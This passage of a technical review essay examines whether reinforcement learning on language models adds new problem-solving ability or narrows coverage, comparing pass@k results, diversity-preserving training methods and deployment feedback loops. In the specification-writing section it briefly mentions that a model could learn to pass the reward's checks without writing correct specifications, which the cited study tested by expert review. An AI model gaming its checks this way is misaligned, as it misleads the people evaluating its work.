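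In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested ProRL with 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 2,048 per question in science, coding, logic and factual recall. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. Out of 3,404 questions, the first version of ProRL solved 36 that its base model never solved, and failed on 163 that the base model solved. The second version gained 48 and lost 175. Few of the gains were in mathematics, where the first version gained 5 questions and lost 56. In Yang's later test on competition problems, the ratio was less lopsided, at three losses for each gain.

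Losses outnumbered gains in all eight of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, which included models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model gained 16 questions and lost 23, and coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Chance can't explain a split of 36 gained and 163 lost. Lucky guesses may explain a little of that gap, since 26 of the 163 lost questions come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2,048 attempts allow a lot of guessing.

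These totals leave out Reasoning Gym, where ProRL did best. Wu and colleagues tested 15 Reasoning Gym tasks separately. ProRL led at every number of attempts on three tasks, while the base model caught up on nine and overtook ProRL on three. The table gives the percentage of questions solved for one of the nine tasks where the base model caught up and for all six of the others.

| Task | Base, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1 | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
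|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Boxnet (moving boxes) | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| Arc_1d (transforming rows of digits) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Dice | 0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Leg counting | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 |
| Power function | 46.5 | 62.4 | 1,024 | 100 | 90.1 |

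Boxnet is the strongest evidence of a new ability, because ProRL still leads the base model by about 15 points after 16,384 attempts. On graph colouring, the base model solved 90% of the questions by 4,096 attempts and was still improving. ProRL solved them all within eight attempts, which is much more efficient, but the base model could already solve most of them given enough attempts.

The scores at the highest attempt counts are rough estimates. On graph colouring, the base model's score jumps from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 76% at 2,048. Doubling the number of independent attempts can't lower a failure rate of 59% below 35% on average, so the expected score at 2,048 is at most 65%. The leg-counting scores move in steps of about two points, which suggests the test has around 50 questions. ProRL's deficit there would then be about five questions. Its score on that task stays at 30% from 2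 attempts to 1,024, so it either solves a question within the first few attempts or doesn't solve it at all.

Part of any gain on these puzzles can come from formatting. The base model often wrote answers in a form that the verifier rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between letters, while ProRL had learned the expected form in training. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and accepted more notations. ProRL's developers used a different procedure when they tested it on Reasoning Gym, so their scores may overstate how much the model's reasoning improved.

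### Developers' own measurements

Two other developers report gains at every number of attempts they tested. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, using 8 to 128 attempts per problem. The trained model scored higher throughout that range in both mathematics and code. On AIME 2025, its lead shrank from 8.3 points at 8 attempts to 1.2 points at 128, which is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test. On a recent version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it led by 5 points at 128 attempts.

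The paper attributes the shrinking lead on AIME to the small range of possible answers. This is a plausible partial explanation, since 128 blind guesses would include the right answer about 12% of the time. But a base model that occasionally solves hard problems without guessing would also close the gap as the number of attempts grows.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger model and more realistic work. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. It continued the model's pretraining on code, then trained it with reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Cursor measured the average score and best-of-K, the best score among K attempts at a task, on a held-out set and on tasks from its own benchmark, CursorBench. Both measures rose throughout the reinforcement learning. CursorBench tasks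 come from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions, and their reference solutions change a median of 181 lines.

Cursor concludes that training was "not merely reweighting a fixed pool of reasoning paths". The evidence doesn't establish this, because reweighting alone can raise best-of-K. The report's discussion gives no value for K, which matters because crossovers often appear only after dozens of attempts. If K was 8 or 16, ProRL would have passed the same test on leg counting, where it fell behind with more attempts. Cursor also measured its own model on a private benchmark, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison with a larger K. The result shows that improving average performance on long coding tasks need not reduce best-of-K at the values Cursor used.

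### Writing formal specifications

The clearest case of added coverage comes from *AUXSPEC*. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate programming problems from English into formal specifications in Lean, a language whose software can check proofs. A specification defines which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. It counts as a success only if it compiles, passes a fixed set of test cases and is judged by several language models to capture the problem, so a model can't easily succeed by luck.

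Wang and colleagues' base model was Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on 19,492 worked examples, most of them produced with other models. One pass of reinforcement learning through 13,637 tasks raised its success rate on new problems from 18.7% to 65.7%. They then gave the models from before and after reinforcement learning up to 256 attempts at each of the 300 test problems.

| Solved within 256 attempts | Problems |
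|---|---|
| By both models | 256 |
| Only by the trained model | 33 |
| Only by the base model | 1 |
| By neither | 10 |

The trained model reached 96.3%, compared with 85.7% for the base model. With only eight attempts, the trained model already scored 88.2%. This is the reverse of the ProRL result, and the ratio of 33 to 1 is too large to be noise.

It is less clear how many of the 33 problems the base model could not solve with more attempts. After 256 failed attempts at a problem, the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate is still 1.2%. The base model's score was also still rising, by 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points over the last three doublings of the number of attempts. If each further doubling added two thirds as much as the one before, the score would level off near 91%, still below the trained model's. That extrapolation is uncertain because it rests on only three numbers. A few thousand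 attempts at each of the 33 problems could show how many the base model can solve.

Another possible weakness is that the training reward used the same kinds of checks as the test, so a model could learn to pass the checks without writing correct specifications. Expert reviewers sampled 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90 of them, so most successes seem real. The trained models also improved on Verina, an outside benchmark that scores specifications against human-written reference versions.

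Some of the gain may come from recovering abilities the model had before fine-tuning. The original Qwen model scored 84.1% on AIME 2025, and fine-tuning on specifications cut its score to 31.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.3%, although the training tasks were specifications and programs, not competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning evidently restored abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed, and some of the 33 newly solved problems may depend on them.

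The training signal was also richer than a pass-or-fail mark. In 37% of the groups of 16 attempts at a specification, no attempt succeeded, so the model could not have learned from them with a binary reward. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit, such as 0.1 for an output that failed to compile, 0.2 for one that compiled but failed its tests and 1 for one that passed everything. With partial credit, some attempts scored higher than others in 88% of the groups without a success. In another 40% of each training batch, the model had to repair its own failed attempts using the compiler's error messages or the judges' comments, which contain information it could not get from its own samples.

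### Practice on the parts

A model can start solving new problems without learning any new step. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the problem in 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of attempts, and has an 8% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training on other problems raises the reliability of each step to 80%, the model solves the problem in 33% of attempts. In an evaluation, the problem would look like one that only the trained model can solve.

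Something like this probably happened in the specification experiment. Every specification needs to compile, and the share of attempts and repairs that failed to compile, counting both specifications and programs, fell from 49.0% in the larger model's first 40 training steps to 15.5% in its last 40. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for ProRL's leads on graph colouring, boxnet and arc_1d, but did not test it. Improving a part that all problems share also needn't make any problem harder to solve, much as a policy loses nothing by concentrating on a strategy that is at least as good as every other on every problem.

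In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested when such improvement occurs, using puzzles for which they controlled the methods a model knew. The puzzles use arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. The model is given a list of operations and must find either the result from the starting value (evaluation) or the starting value from the result (inversion). It can work forward through the operations, which suits evaluation, or backward from the result, which suits inversion.

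Researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions to problems with two to five operations, where the solutions used one method or both. They then applied GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The table shows the percentage of new problems with six to nine operations that each model solved on the first try.

| Training | Backward method only | Forward method only | Both methods |
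|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| Then GRPO on 2–5 operations | 18.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| Then GRPO on 6–9 operations | 50.8 | 58.3 | 95.7 |

The model that knew both methods initially chose between them at random, but within about 40 steps of GRPO on the harder problems, it learned to work forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. Liu's theory of unavoidable losses assumes that a policy uses the same mix of strategies on every problem, but this model did not. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, it used the forward method about 90% of the time and still solved nearly everything, because it used the backward method on the problems that needed it. However, the wording of these puzzles makes the two types easy to tell apart, whereas it is rarely obvious which method will work on a competition problem.

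Reinforcement learning also made a method the model had already learned more reliable. The backward-only model rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems, but only when it was trained on problems harder than those in its fine-tuning data. No run produced a new method. The forward-only model stayed at about 11% on inversion and never learned to work backward.

A further experiment chained several small problems, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Reinforcement learning substantially improved the model's accuracy on chains of three to five problems when the fine-tuning data included chains of two. If the data included only separate problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem in the chain.

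A likely reason is that successes were too rare for GRPO to learn from. If the untrained model completes a chain once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. A few two-part examples could raise the success rate enough for GRPO to start learning. But the starting data may not always need such examples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their result conflicts with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately.

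### Which conditions matter?

A weak base model has more room for gains, but it can still lose abilities. OLMo-2-1B, one of the weaker models that Wu and colleagues tested, gained 83 questions, more than any other model, but lost 104. Strong models can also improve. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* began with a deliberately strong fine-tuned model, which still improved at 128 attempts.

A model can also be too weak to benefit. When Wang and colleagues tried their task on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of its 1,200 attempted specifications compiled. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised its pass@4 to 4.0%, and 80 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 32.3%. The useful starting point seems to be a model that usually fails but gets far enough for its better attempts to earn more reward than its worse ones.

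Tasks that are hard to solve by luck make a gain easier to detect, because the base model can't catch up by guessing, but they don't make a gain more likely. In programming too, ProRL gained 10 problems and lost 21 on one version of LiveCodeBench, and Yue and colleagues had already found crossovers in code.

Of the conditions for new abilities, long training has the least support. The specification experiment trained for only 208 steps, while ProRL's much longer run ended with a net loss on most kinds of test. Wu and colleagues also followed a separate DAPO run on ProRL's base model, which had gained 13 OlympiadBench problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. In Yue and colleagues' long GRPO run, success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues leave open whether far more training could eventually reverse this.

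Task variety and difficulty look more promising than length. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice and favoured harder tasks later in the run, and the specification model was trained on each task only once. This fits the earlier evidence that repeated training on solved problems reduces coverage. But none of these experiments varied only the range of tasks, so the role of variety remains a guess.

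Skills that combine have the best experimental support, but even they are not enough without a reward for success. Wang and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the same specification data, on its own samples without rewarding correct specifications. Instead, a larger model scored each token by the probability it assigned to that token. Token entropy fell from 0.451 to 0.012 within 100 steps. The smaller model came to use one form of specification in 59% of its attempts, up from 12.5%, and only 2% of those compiled. Its pass@4 fell from 24.3% to 5.3%. The same model had reached 82.7% when trained with a reward for working specifications.

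## What keeps alternatives alive, and at what cost?

Developers can preserve some variety by controlling clipping and entropy, averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, or mixing reference data into the training set. Other remedies change the training objective, the penalty or the reward. Most of them do better than plain GRPO when the model gets many attempts. Their effect on first-try accuracy varies, though some seem to improve it too.

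### Training for many attempts

RLVR normally maximises the success rate p on each problem. A developer who expects to draw k answers and verify them all could instead maximise pass@k. Its slope is

d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

By the chain rule, the pass@k gradient for a problem with success rate p is its ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 8, this weight is 0.06 when p = 0.5 and 5.6 when p = 0.05. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. A correct answer changes the outcome only in that case, so there is little to gain on a problem that the model already solves half the time.

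The pass@k weight is highest for problems the model never solves, but the model has no correct answers to learn from on those problems. The ordinary gradient contains a factor of p(1 − p), which is largest at a success rate of one half. Multiplying it by the pass@k weight moves the peak to p = 1/(k + 1). Training for pass@8 therefore gives the largest gradient on problems the model solves about one time in nine.

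In practice, the developer draws a group of more than k answers and scores each one by what it adds. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, define the advantage of an answer as

average pass@k of the sets of k answers that include it − average pass@k of the sets that leave it out

Suppose 2 of 8 answers pass and k is 4. Sets of four that include a given correct answer always succeed, while sets without it succeed 57% of the time, so that answer gets an advantage of +0.43. Each wrong answer gets −0.14. If five or more of the eight pass, every set of four contains a success, so all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

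Training for pass@k can therefore lower first-try accuracy, because it adds little reward for raising a model's reliability from 60% to 95%. In Liu's example of shared strategies, strategy A solves 80% of problems, B solves the rest, and the base policy uses A 60% of the time, for a pass@1 of 0.56. The policy with the best pass@2 uses A 80% of the time and has a pass@1 of 0.68. The policy with the best pass@8 uses A only 55% of the time, and its pass@1 is 0.53, lower than before training.

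Another weakness is gradient noise. An earlier method, PKPO, scores an answer only by how much it improves on k − 1 others, so no advantage is ever negative, which makes the gradient noisier. In the example with two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer gets +0.57 and each wrong one gets 0. Takashiro and colleagues' version subtracts a baseline so that the advantages in each group add up to zero. This cut the variance of the gradient by 77% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher than with PKPO for that model and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

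Pass@k also doesn't reward variety among correct answers to the same problem, since a policy that always gives the same correct answer gets a perfect score. For any one problem, the pass@k gradient points in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient, so a common correct answer still gains more probability than a rare one.

Giving hard problems extra weight is risky if answers are graded unreliably. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied training without known answers, where the majority vote among the model's own answers counts as correct. There, training for pass@k recovered only part of the lost pass@k, and performance declined over time. The majority is most often wrong on problems where the model's answers differ, and a pass@k objective gives those problems the most weight. Their method has the model check candidate answers to those problems,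 and rewards varied answer lengths on problems where the answers mostly match. It raised pass@1 by an average of 9.8 points and pass@16 by 18.7 over standard training without known answers.

### Penalties for abandoning answers

The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, and researchers call it the reverse KL. An answer that the policy has almost stopped writing hardly counts in that average, so the penalty for dropping it is limited. The forward KL averages over the base model's outputs instead:

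forward KL = Σ base(y) log(base(y) / policy(y))

This penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability for any output the base model can produce approaches zero. The table shows both penalties for a base model that gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

| Policy's probability of the second answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
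| 0.0001 | 0.29 | 1.74 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.29 | no limit |

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in a method called DPH-RL. The base model first attempts each training problem eight times. Problems it almost always solves (at least six successes for a Llama model, seven for Qwen) go into an easier group, and the rest go into a harder one. The policy trains for reward on the harder group, with no penalty. On the easier group, it gets no reward, only a penalty for moving away from the base model's stored correct answers. The penalty is either the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that never exceeds 0.69.

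Minimising the forward-KL penalty amounts to imitating the stored answers, because the base model's probabilities stay fixed. The forward-KL version of DPH-RL therefore combines reinforcement learning on harder problems with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on easier ones.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to turn questions into database queries, using problems from the Bird dataset, and also tested it on the Spider dataset. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the model's most likely answer and the percentage solved within 16 attempts.

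| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Reward and Jensen–Shannon penalty on every problem | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

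Both standard versions of DPH-RL beat GRPO in every column but fall short of the base model at 16 attempts. The tradeoff is clearest in the last row, where the penalty applied to every problem. That model scored highest of all the trained models at 16 attempts on both datasets, and beat the base model on Bird, but its single-answer accuracy was lower than GRPO's.

On Bird, the reverse KL preserved as much pass@16 as the forward KL, but the forward KL did much better outside the training data. After training on database queries, average performance on six mathematics benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, fell from 60.4% to 52.4% with GRPO and to 48.5% with the reverse KL, while with the forward KL it was 61.0%.

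The exponential tilt is the exact optimum under a reverse KL penalty, and it keeps all correct answers in their original proportions. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that the reverse KL in theory pushes a policy toward a single solution. The problem arises in practice because training estimates the reverse KL from the policy's own samples, which no longer include the answers it has dropped. Stored samples from the base model reintroduce those answers.

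### Protecting problems the base model rarely solves

DPH-RL keeps the model from changing on problems the base model nearly always solves, while the method in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) protects problems the base model rarely solves.

Zhou argues that the problems a model stops solving after GRPO are mainly those the base model solved in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Many groups of eight attempts at such problems contain no correct answer and so produce no update. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights, so the rare solution may disappear before GRPO reinforces it.

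In Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA), an unchanged copy of the base model attempts each problem eight times. If the copy succeeds at least once, the policy trains on that problem with ordinary GRPO. Otherwise, the policy gets only a penalty for moving away from the base model. PBA repeats this check every 100 steps and protects about 70% of the training problems. The penalty uses the reverse KL, which can't restore a solution that the policy no longer produces, so, as Zhou notes, the protection has to start before the solution is gone.

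In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, average pass@1 was 29.0% with PBA and 25.1% with GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, PBA reached 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Zhou also compared PBA with simpler changes, running each once.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 300 of 1,000 | 25.0 | 70.2 |
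| KL penalty on all problems | 23.8 | 70.3 |
| Entropy bonus | 22.9 | 70.8 |
| GRPO, leaving out the protected problems | 26.7 | 70.5 |
| PBA | 28.8 | 73.2 |

The general KL penalty and the entropy bonus increased coverage but lowered first-try accuracy (pass@1). Stopping early did not lower pass@1, which had already reached its final level. Zhou did not tune these alternatives, so better settings might narrow PBA's lead.

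The diagnosis doesn't explain why pass@1 also improved. Preserving a solution that appears in 1% of attempts adds only 0.01 to that problem's pass@1. Leaving out the protected problems also raised pass@1, so some of the gain probably comes from concentrating the updates on problems with usable successes.

Some of the reported numbers also need checking. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 rarely solved problems and PBA only 91. But the paper also reports that GRPO lost 201 problems of all kinds, which is impossible unless the two counts cover different sets of problems. GRPO's averages of 25.1% and 68.3% also exactly match what Yue and colleagues found after 150 steps of their own Omni-MATH run, although Zhou trained for 1,000 updates and presents the results as new measurements. This could be a coincidence, but PBA needs independent replication.

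PBA's approach also seems to conflict with the overtraining experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, who raised pass@256 by training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. PBA withholds such problems from reward training. The update rule may explain the difference. In the experiments, a group of eight failures still made the wrong answers less probable, whereas GRPO provides no learning signal from such a group.

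### Learning from failures and rare successes

*CoRPO* (2025) cites evidence from Zhu and colleagues (2025) that incorrect samples are especially useful for preserving diversity. Training that only penalised wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while training that only rewarded correct ones reduced diversity.

This is surprising, because the two kinds of training use rewards that differ only by a constant, so their average update on fresh samples is the same. Both therefore favour the more common of two correct answers.

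When training rewards successes, the balance between two correct answers depends on which of them the batch happens to contain, whereas penalizing a given wrong answer changes their probabilities by the same amounts whichever correct answers are in the batch. Training on failures also stops once the model no longer makes mistakes, while training on successes continues and lets the probabilities drift. Training on failures should therefore reduce the loss of correct answers through chance, but not the loss that happens because one answer started out more probable.

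He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, instead changed the reward for successes. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, where a lucky guess can't pass. With GRPO, the model did better than the base model when given a few attempts per theorem but worse when given many, up to the 512 they tested. They ranked 32 attempts at each theorem by their probability before training. The higher a correct proof ranked, the more often GRPO had raised its probability, and the lowest-ranked correct proofs almost never became more likely.

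Their unlikeliness reward reduces the reward for a correct answer by up to 25%, with the largest reduction for the most probable answer in the group. This modest change can have a large effect on the advantages. If seven of eight answers are correct and the wrong one is the least probable, the most probable answer gets an advantage of only +0.04 and the least probable correct answer gets +0.70. Plain GRPO would give each correct answer +0.38.

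He and colleagues counted how many of 9,600 theorems each model proved during one pass through the training set, with 32 attempts at each. The base model proved 7,707, plain GRPO 7,860, and GRPO with the unlikeliness reward 8,023. On held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved results with many attempts and slightly worsened them with one or two. These runs also used a stronger KL penalty, but in a separate test that penalty alone prevented the decline without improving much on the base model.

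Also making two updates per batch raised the count to 8,065. According to He and colleagues, clipping stops the updates for common proofs first, so the later updates apply to the rarer ones. This benefit may not carry over to other tasks, because in Petrenko and colleagues' experiments the method that reused its batches lost far more entropy.

The unlikeliness reward ranks answers by the probability of their whole text, so an unusual wording of a common proof earns as much as a new proof method of the same rank. Longer proofs also tend to rank as less probable just because they contain more tokens. He et al. limited proofs to 512 tokens and leave open whether the reward works for models that reason at length.

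A bonus can also depend on how often the policy has already produced each final answer. According to Takashiro and colleagues, these count-based bonuses can work but need careful tuning against the main reward. If a problem has only one right answer, every other answer that earns the bonus is wrong. The bonus can still help a model find its first correct answer, but it can't preserve a second method of reaching the same answer.

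### Is there a price that no method can avoid?

Liu also calculates what he calls the price frontier, the best possible tradeoff between first-try accuracy (pass@1) and losses on individual problems. In his model of shared strategies, the developer maximises pass@1 while keeping each problem's success rate at or above a fraction γ of its base rate. The table applies this model to the example in which A solves 80% of problems and B solves the rest.

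| Required fraction γ | A's share | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

At γ = 1, performance is not allowed to drop on any problem, and the whole gain in pass@1 disappears. Liu proves that the gain always disappears under exclusive specialisation, where each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can.

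PBA seems to contradict this, since it beat GRPO on both measures and stayed ahead of the base model at every k up to 256. Liu replies that plain GRPO was not on the frontier, so a better method could improve both measures at once. This can happen if training leaves probability on strategies that never work. Suppose the base policy uses A 30% of the time, B 20% and a useless strategy the other 50%. The exponential tilt (here with τ = 3) moves probability to A, but it takes some of that from B and leaves some on the useless strategy.

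| Policy | A | B | Useless strategy | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| After the tilt | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Best policy with γ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

The best policy takes weight only from the useless strategy, so pass@1 rises from 0.28 to 0.68 without making any problem harder. Liu's zero-gain result doesn't apply here, because there are no problems that only the useless strategy solves. Real base models may also put a lot of weight on useless strategies. The base model in Zhou's experiment failed on 90% of its attempts.

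Even under exclusive specialisation, a method can raise pass@1 without a crossover. Liu claims in the abstract that "removing the crossover entirely costs the entire pass@1 gain", but the theorem covers only the stricter condition that no problem gets worse. In the earlier example where the base policy used A 20% of the time, raising A's share to 50% made B's problems harder to solve, yet the trained policy still scored higher than the base policy at every k. PBA could work similarly. By Zhou's count, it failed on some problems that the base model had solved, but both averages rose.

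Liu also suggests that PBA has only postponed the crossover to a larger number of attempts. This is possible, since PBA's lead over the base model shrank from 10.1 points at 64 attempts to 3.9 at 256. If the lead shrank by as much again between 256 and 1,024 attempts, the base model would then be ahead. Zhou drew only 256 samples per problem, so the claim is untested.

Liu's reply makes the theory hard to refute, because any method that improves both measures can count as evidence that the older method was off the frontier. A test of the theory would measure how often each strategy solves each problem, calculate the frontier from those rates and check whether any method goes beyond it. Training could go beyond this frontier by improving a strategy, or by teaching the model which strategy suits which problem, as GRPO did in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' puzzles.

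## Do deployment loops entrench a predecessor's dominant strategies?

A deployed model leaves records of its work, and developers can train its successor on them, sometimes without planning to. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, point out that users tend to share a model's output on the web when it is good, and that later models train on scraped web pages. Companies that sell coding assistants can train on their models' output more directly, because they have their own product's logs and can see which suggestions users keep.

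Deployment loops could entrench a predecessor's dominant strategies in three steps. First, logs contain only methods the predecessor tried. Selection then rewards the attempt a user happened to see, which usually followed the predecessor's most common method. Finally, developers judge the successor by how often it succeeds on single attempts, so they may not notice when rarer methods disappear. Each step is plausible, but products differ from benchmarks in ways that can weaken or strengthen the effect.

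### From benchmark to product

Rare methods are easier to find in a product's logs than in a training batch. A method that the model uses 0.1% of the time rarely appears in a group of eight samples, but a log of a million traces contains it about 1,000 times. Failure to sample rare methods should therefore be a smaller problem in deployment loops than in GRPO, unless the predecessor had almost stopped using them.

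More importantly, the logs rarely contain a second attempt at the same task. A user who gets an adequate answer moves on, so nobody finds out whether another method would have worked better.

In the earlier two-strategy example, where A solves 80% of tasks and B the rest, keeping an equal number of correct samples for every task stopped A from taking over. A developer with only one attempt per task can't do this, because a failed task leaves no correct sample to keep. A's share then reaches 99% in three rounds.

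Retries weaken the effect. If users try each task up to three times and the developer keeps the successful attempt, A's share after three rounds is 94%. With up to r tries per task, each round multiplies B's share by about r/4 once B is rare, because there are four A tasks for every B task but each B task gets r chances. B therefore still dies out with three tries, though slowly. With five it would recover, but few users are likely to try that many times.

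The last step of the argument, that product measures can miss the loss of a rare method, is the strongest. Most of these measures, such as the share of edits that users accept, are averages over single attempts. Suppose 2% of tasks need a rare method and the predecessor solves those tasks 20% of the time. If the successor loses the method entirely, average success drops by only 0.4 percentage points, which a small improvement on ordinary tasks would hide. Cursor's best-of-K results for Composer 2 are an exception, although they don't settle what happens at large K.

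### Where new alternatives come from

Users correct outputs as well as accepting or rejecting them, for instance by telling a coding assistant to use a database query instead of a loop. The rest of that trace uses a method the model wouldn't have started by itself. The Countdown experiments suggest that models can often complete a method once someone else has started it, at least when little work remains.

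Whether such traces restore variety depends on how the developer uses them. A filter that keeps only conversations without complaints discards them. Training on an unedited trace mostly teaches the model to use the query when a user asks for it. To make the model more likely to propose the query unprompted, the developer would have to pair the final solution with the original request.

New tasks can expose a method's limits, and developers can respond by changing the agent's tools as well as retraining it. Cognition, which also trains coding agents, reports noticing that its agent lacked efficient tools for looking up definitions and references in code. The company built the tools, added them to both the product and the training setup, and retrained the model. Production feedback thus led to a new way of working that the model could not have learned from a selection of old traces, which were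 generated without those tools.

Data from outside the loop can also preserve alternatives, as in the earlier example with half reference data. In a related result, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that two models training on each other's outputs as well as their own both settle at a stable point if the share of real data is large enough, under standard smoothness assumptions.

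The experiments measured how well outputs matched users' preferences, not how varied the outputs were, so a stable loop could still produce a narrow range of outputs. They do show that selection can have unexpected effects when models share data. In one test, users of one image generator preferred warm colours and users of a second preferred cool ones. Raising the user-selected share of the first model's data from 50% to 60% improved its match with its own users when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the second model, but worsened the match in a setting with more data from the second model. Another company's traces might contain methods that a coding assistant's predecessor lacked, but a popular model's traces might also spread the same few methods to all its competitors.

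Developers can also go back to a base model that has not been through the loop. According to Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, Composer 2.5 builds on the same open checkpoint of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2, which suggests that it did not inherit Composer 2's weights. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) argues that a model's diversity depends most directly on its pretraining data, so a restart should bring back much of the original range. But training the restarted model on its predecessor's selected traces reintroduces the predecessor's preferences. A newly pretrained model may also inherit these preferences through web text. Corrêa and colleagues say that GPT-3.5's training data included web text that users had produced with GPT-3.

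### Five generations of a planning model

Corrêa and colleagues simulated a deployment loop with Qwen3 4B and three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld the model restacks blocks, in Rovers it schedules the work of robots on Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto targets. There were 1,000 tasks of each kind, and every round had four steps:

1. The current model attempts every task.
2. A program checks the plans and discards the invalid ones.
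3. The valid traces join those of all earlier generations. If a task has several, only the one with the shortest plan stays, and ties go to the trace with fewer reasoning tokens.
4. Fine-tuning on these traces produces the next generation.

The main text describes each generation as fine-tuned from the one before, but according to the appendix, fine-tuning started from the original Qwen model every time. If the appendix is right, the weights were reset each round, and earlier generations influenced later ones only through the traces.

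After five generations, the average number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in Blocksworld, 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban. Selection was essential to these gains. A Blocksworld version without it trained its fifth generation on 4,017 traces instead of 356 and solved 79 tasks instead of 154. Later generations also found longer plans. The original model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35.

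The models were tested on their training tasks, so remembering solutions could explain some of the gain. It can't explain most of it, because a model had to solve each task once before any solution to it entered the data. The fifth generation also solved an average of only 154 Blocksworld tasks, although its training set contained valid plans for 356. But without a separate test set, it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new tasks.

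Corrêa and colleagues ran everything three times and recorded the average number of tasks solved, the number solved in all three runs, the length of the plans and the amount of reasoning. They did not count distinct plans or methods, or measure success over many attempts, so it is unclear whether the model lost alternatives along the way.

These counts still limit how many tasks the model could have solved in at least one of the three runs. In Blocksworld, the fifth generation had 462 successes across its runs, 114 of them from the 38 tasks it solved every time. Each other task accounts for at most two of the remaining 348 successes, so the model solved at least 174 more tasks, for a total of at least 212. The original model had 156 successes, 15 of them from the 5 tasks it solved every time, so it solved at most 146 different tasks. The same calculation works for the other puzzles.

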